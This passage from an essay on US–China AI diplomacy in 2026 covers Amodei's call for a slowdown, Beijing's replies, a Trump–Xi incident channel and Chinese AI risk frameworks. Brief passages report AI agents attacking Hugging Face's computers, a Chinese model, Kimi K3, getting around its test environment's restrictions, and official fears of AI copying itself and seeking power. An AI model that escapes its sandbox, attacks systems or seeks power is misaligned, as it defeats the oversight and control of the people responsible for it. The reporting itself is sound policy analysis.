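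Some simple arithmetic shows why he wanted both a slowdown and a longer lead. Suppose American companies are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their former speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. China catches up after t months, when:

t × (1 − s) = L

During those t months the Americans make only s × t months of progress, so they delay the frontier by t − s × t months, which also equals L. The time they gain before China catches up therefore equals their lead, however much they slow down. With the lead of about six months that Scher and colleagues assumed, they would gain about six months. Amodei's one or two extra years would require another 6 to 18 months, which could come from a wider lead or a Chinese slowdown. Chinese companies might also slow down on their own if they had no American models to follow, which would reduce the shortfall.

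Altman and Musk endorsed the proposal, and Parekh adds that the head of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. President Trump dismissed the calls. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

Many Americans also distrusted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but a rule that slows everyone does tend to benefit whoever is ahead.

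### Two days of replies

The first Chinese response came on 13 September, when Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that the Communist Party controls, published an editorial calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In the Chinese text, though, the newspaper accepts that rapid progress has brought real safety risks, including a crisis of lost control, and calls this a problem shared by all humanity. It objects to the order of events in Amodei's plan, in which the United States first chokes off China's supplies to widen its lead and then negotiates a joint slowdown on its own terms.

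They object to three measures in particular: the ban on chips and chipmaking machines, the crackdown on distillation, and tighter protection of American models against theft. The third objection is odd, because any limit on training would be much less useful if a thief could copy a dangerous model. They conclude that controlling the pace of AI is meaningless if China is left out, and most supporters of a mutual pause roughly agree.

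The next day a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the essay, mentioning both the call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026) records his full three-sentence answer. Guo said that everyone should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance. He did not say which of the reporter's two points he considered fear-mongering, or whether AI should develop more slowly.

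Press reports differ on which ministry replied. Stan attributes one response to the Commerce Ministry, which reportedly treated the essay as evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony". The Foreign Ministry's transcript confirms that the ministry replied, and the hegemony remark may have concerned another dispute. A few days before the essay appeared, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Commerce Ministry dismissed that accusation as groundless and said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The distinction between the disputes matters a little because a reply about distillation is not evidence of how Beijing sees a slowdown.

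Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls Amodei's position contradictory, because Amodei admits that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation but tries to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, says companies gain political importance and a higher valuation by describing AI as decisive for civilisation, but also says people should take the long-term risks seriously.

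The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a magazine article on AI risk on 13 September. He can hardly have written it in response to an essay that had appeared the day before, though some coverage treated it as part of the same exchange, so it is better evidence of what worried him than a reply would have been. According to the Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), he put threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and foreign influence operations, and cyberthreats second. He did not mention human extinction. Chen also warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

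### Restraint, the messenger or the chip controls

The Chinese replies mainly criticized the chip controls. The editorial writers and Xiang accepted that AI raises safety problems that countries need to address together, but objected to discussing them while the United States tried to widen its lead. In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society, asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power.

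Beijing had also distrusted Anthropic for some time. In May the company had published a policy paper recommending tougher measures to slow Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the paper in June, three months before the call for a slowdown. Few people were worse placed than Amodei to persuade China, and the research on criticism from rivals suggests that China would have resisted his call even without the chip controls.

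The distrust extended beyond state media. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, posted personal reflections, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match his own programming skills within six months to a year, and was unhappy about it. But he thought that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training runs, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and believed companies should offer it to everyone openly and cheaply.

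Liu's post spread widely, but it is only one person's opinion. Still, it describes the prisoner's dilemma from a participant's point of view. He apparently would have preferred a slower race, but he saw an American lead as a danger in itself, so a plan to extend that lead gave him another reason to keep working.

Some evidence also suggests that Beijing did not want a slowdown on any terms then available. None of the replies included an offer to slow Chinese development if the United States dropped its controls. On the same weekend, at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community led by China. Releasing models openly helps poorer countries and weakens American companies, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a government preparing to restrain frontier AI would probably be more cautious about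 open release.

Beijing explicitly rejected the controls and the messenger but did not answer the question of restraint. The chip controls may also have been a convenient reason to refuse something it didn't want. To find out, the United States would have to offer a mutual, monitored slowdown and be willing to negotiate over some of the controls. Amodei has not proposed that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, he still wants talks with China alongside "holding the line on export controls", and he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

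Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a different order. He works at the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, and thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

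China would find this signal more believable than an essay, because American companies would lose something by pausing. But a pause would also give China time to catch up before promising anything, and Carter's decision on the neutron bomb is a discouraging precedent. A short pause with a fixed end date would limit that risk but send a weaker signal. The choice depends partly on how far ahead the United States is and how quickly each side could tell whether the other had stopped.

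### A hotline and no limits

Trump and Xi discussed AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that they set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

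The channel could still be useful. If American AI agents attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent a military response. Each government has a selfish reason to want such a channel, so neither needs public pressure to keep it going. But the White House did not say what would count as an incident, and a government running a secret project would be unlikely to report its own accidents.

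Neither country agreed to limit what its companies build. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". This position rules out in advance the kind of agreement that MIRI and most supporters of a pause want.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Bessent described the understanding on military decisions. They publicly took opposite positions on AI more generally. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bloomberg quoted Trump as telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His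 language had softened since September, as he had told reporters earlier in November that he didn't mind guardrails, but he still opposed international rules.

Xi had used similar words at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, when he said that AI should "always remain under human control". An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, has also discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster until people can no longer keep up. The Party uses the journal to tell officials what to take seriously, so the phrase is more significant there than it would be in an academic paper. But Xi could say the same things about human control even if China had no intention of training any fewer models. AI companies also say that they want to keep their systems under control.

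Xi currently gives up very little by sounding responsible. While the United States rejects global rules, China can praise cooperation without having to say which limits it would accept. China was in the same position at the talks on autonomous weapons.

Britain may give Beijing a harder choice. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. China and the United States both belong to the G20, and Britain's criticism of Washington is friendlier than Beijing's.

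The compact, as Burnham has described it, would not cap training or ban superintelligence, but it would still be worth having if it included specific duties. Critics could cite a promise to disclose incidents when a company hides one, whereas almost any project is compatible with a promise of "human control". But the G20 works by consensus, and the United States has already asked it not to govern AI, according to Stan. Burnham will probably have to choose between a vague text that Trump accepts and a stronger one that the United States refuses to sign.

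The G20 adopted a rule against commercial hacking in 2015, but by then an American threat of sanctions had persuaded China to accept it. Neither country faces comparable pressure over the Manchester Compact.

### What China fears from AI

Beijing might hold back for its own reasons, even if foreign campaigners have little influence over it. Chinese regulators were writing about losing control of AI two years before Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, traces the idea through official documents. In a safety framework of September 2024, regulators could not rule out future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. A longer version published a year later warned of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on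 the regulator's website connected this to threats to human survival.

According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a newer framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. This is close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down, so Chinese officials apparently share some of his worries, even though they accused him of fear-mongering.

The government has also started to prepare for accidents. Its national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, covers AI safety incidents along with disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics. That April, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Plans like these are better evidence than speeches to foreigners because they are instructions to Chinese officials. But a government can plan for AI emergencies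 and still build AI as fast as possible.

MIRI, which wants a treaty led by the United States and China, has collected official Chinese statements about the dangers of AI to show that Beijing might be willing to negotiate. In one of the best known, at Davos in January 2025, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car and said that you can't step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. The collection is good evidence that Chinese leaders have considered the danger. But it leaves out their many calls for faster progress, so it can't show how much the danger matters to them compared with growth and military power. Ding's comparison is also consistent with either slowing AI down or speeding it up, since good brakes make it safer to drive fast.

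In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Much of this plan to spread AI through the economy needs only today's models, but it shows how much officials expect from the technology. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Leaders who believe that will want safeguards, but they still have a reason to race. In the repeated game, the temptation to race disappears only if they think winning would be fatal or gain them nothing.

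In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Hengesbaugh argues that China has its own reasons to want stronger governance. The most convincing is the Party's concern for control. A system that escaped its operators could spread forbidden information or damage the networks the state depends on, and the Party has invested heavily in controlling both. But Chen's fear of American models could have the opposite effect. If those models threaten China's infrastructure, the obvious response is to build Chinese models that can defend it.

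It is hard to say how much foreign opinion contributed to these concerns. The 2024 framework came after the Bletchley declaration and several meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, so Chinese officials may have borrowed some of the ideas. If they did, persuasion among experts probably influenced them more than condemnation, since hardly anyone abroad had condemned China for training large models. Chinese scientists could also have reached the same conclusions on their own, since they were reading the same research.

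### What Chinese developers have to do

China already restricts its AI companies in ways that the United States does not. Since August 2023 it has required companies to assess and register many chatbots before offering them to the public, mainly to prevent politically forbidden content. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The regulators also said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

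These are real limits on products, and they show that Beijing can make its companies comply when it wants to. None of them caps the computation used in training or bars a company from building a more capable model for internal use. American companies face no such cap either. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators has no equivalent in China, although Chinese standards let developers hire third parties to assess safety.

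A 2025 survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for their latest models, although 17 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The other ten developers may have run tests and reported the results privately to regulators, but foreign governments and Chinese citizens cannot judge unpublished results.

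Outsiders can sometimes test Chinese models themselves, because many Chinese companies release their models for anyone to download. In August 2026, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the restrictions of its test environment. American companies release fewer of their best models this way, so foreigners can examine them less freely. Independent researchers cannot download a model from either country if the company or government keeps it private.
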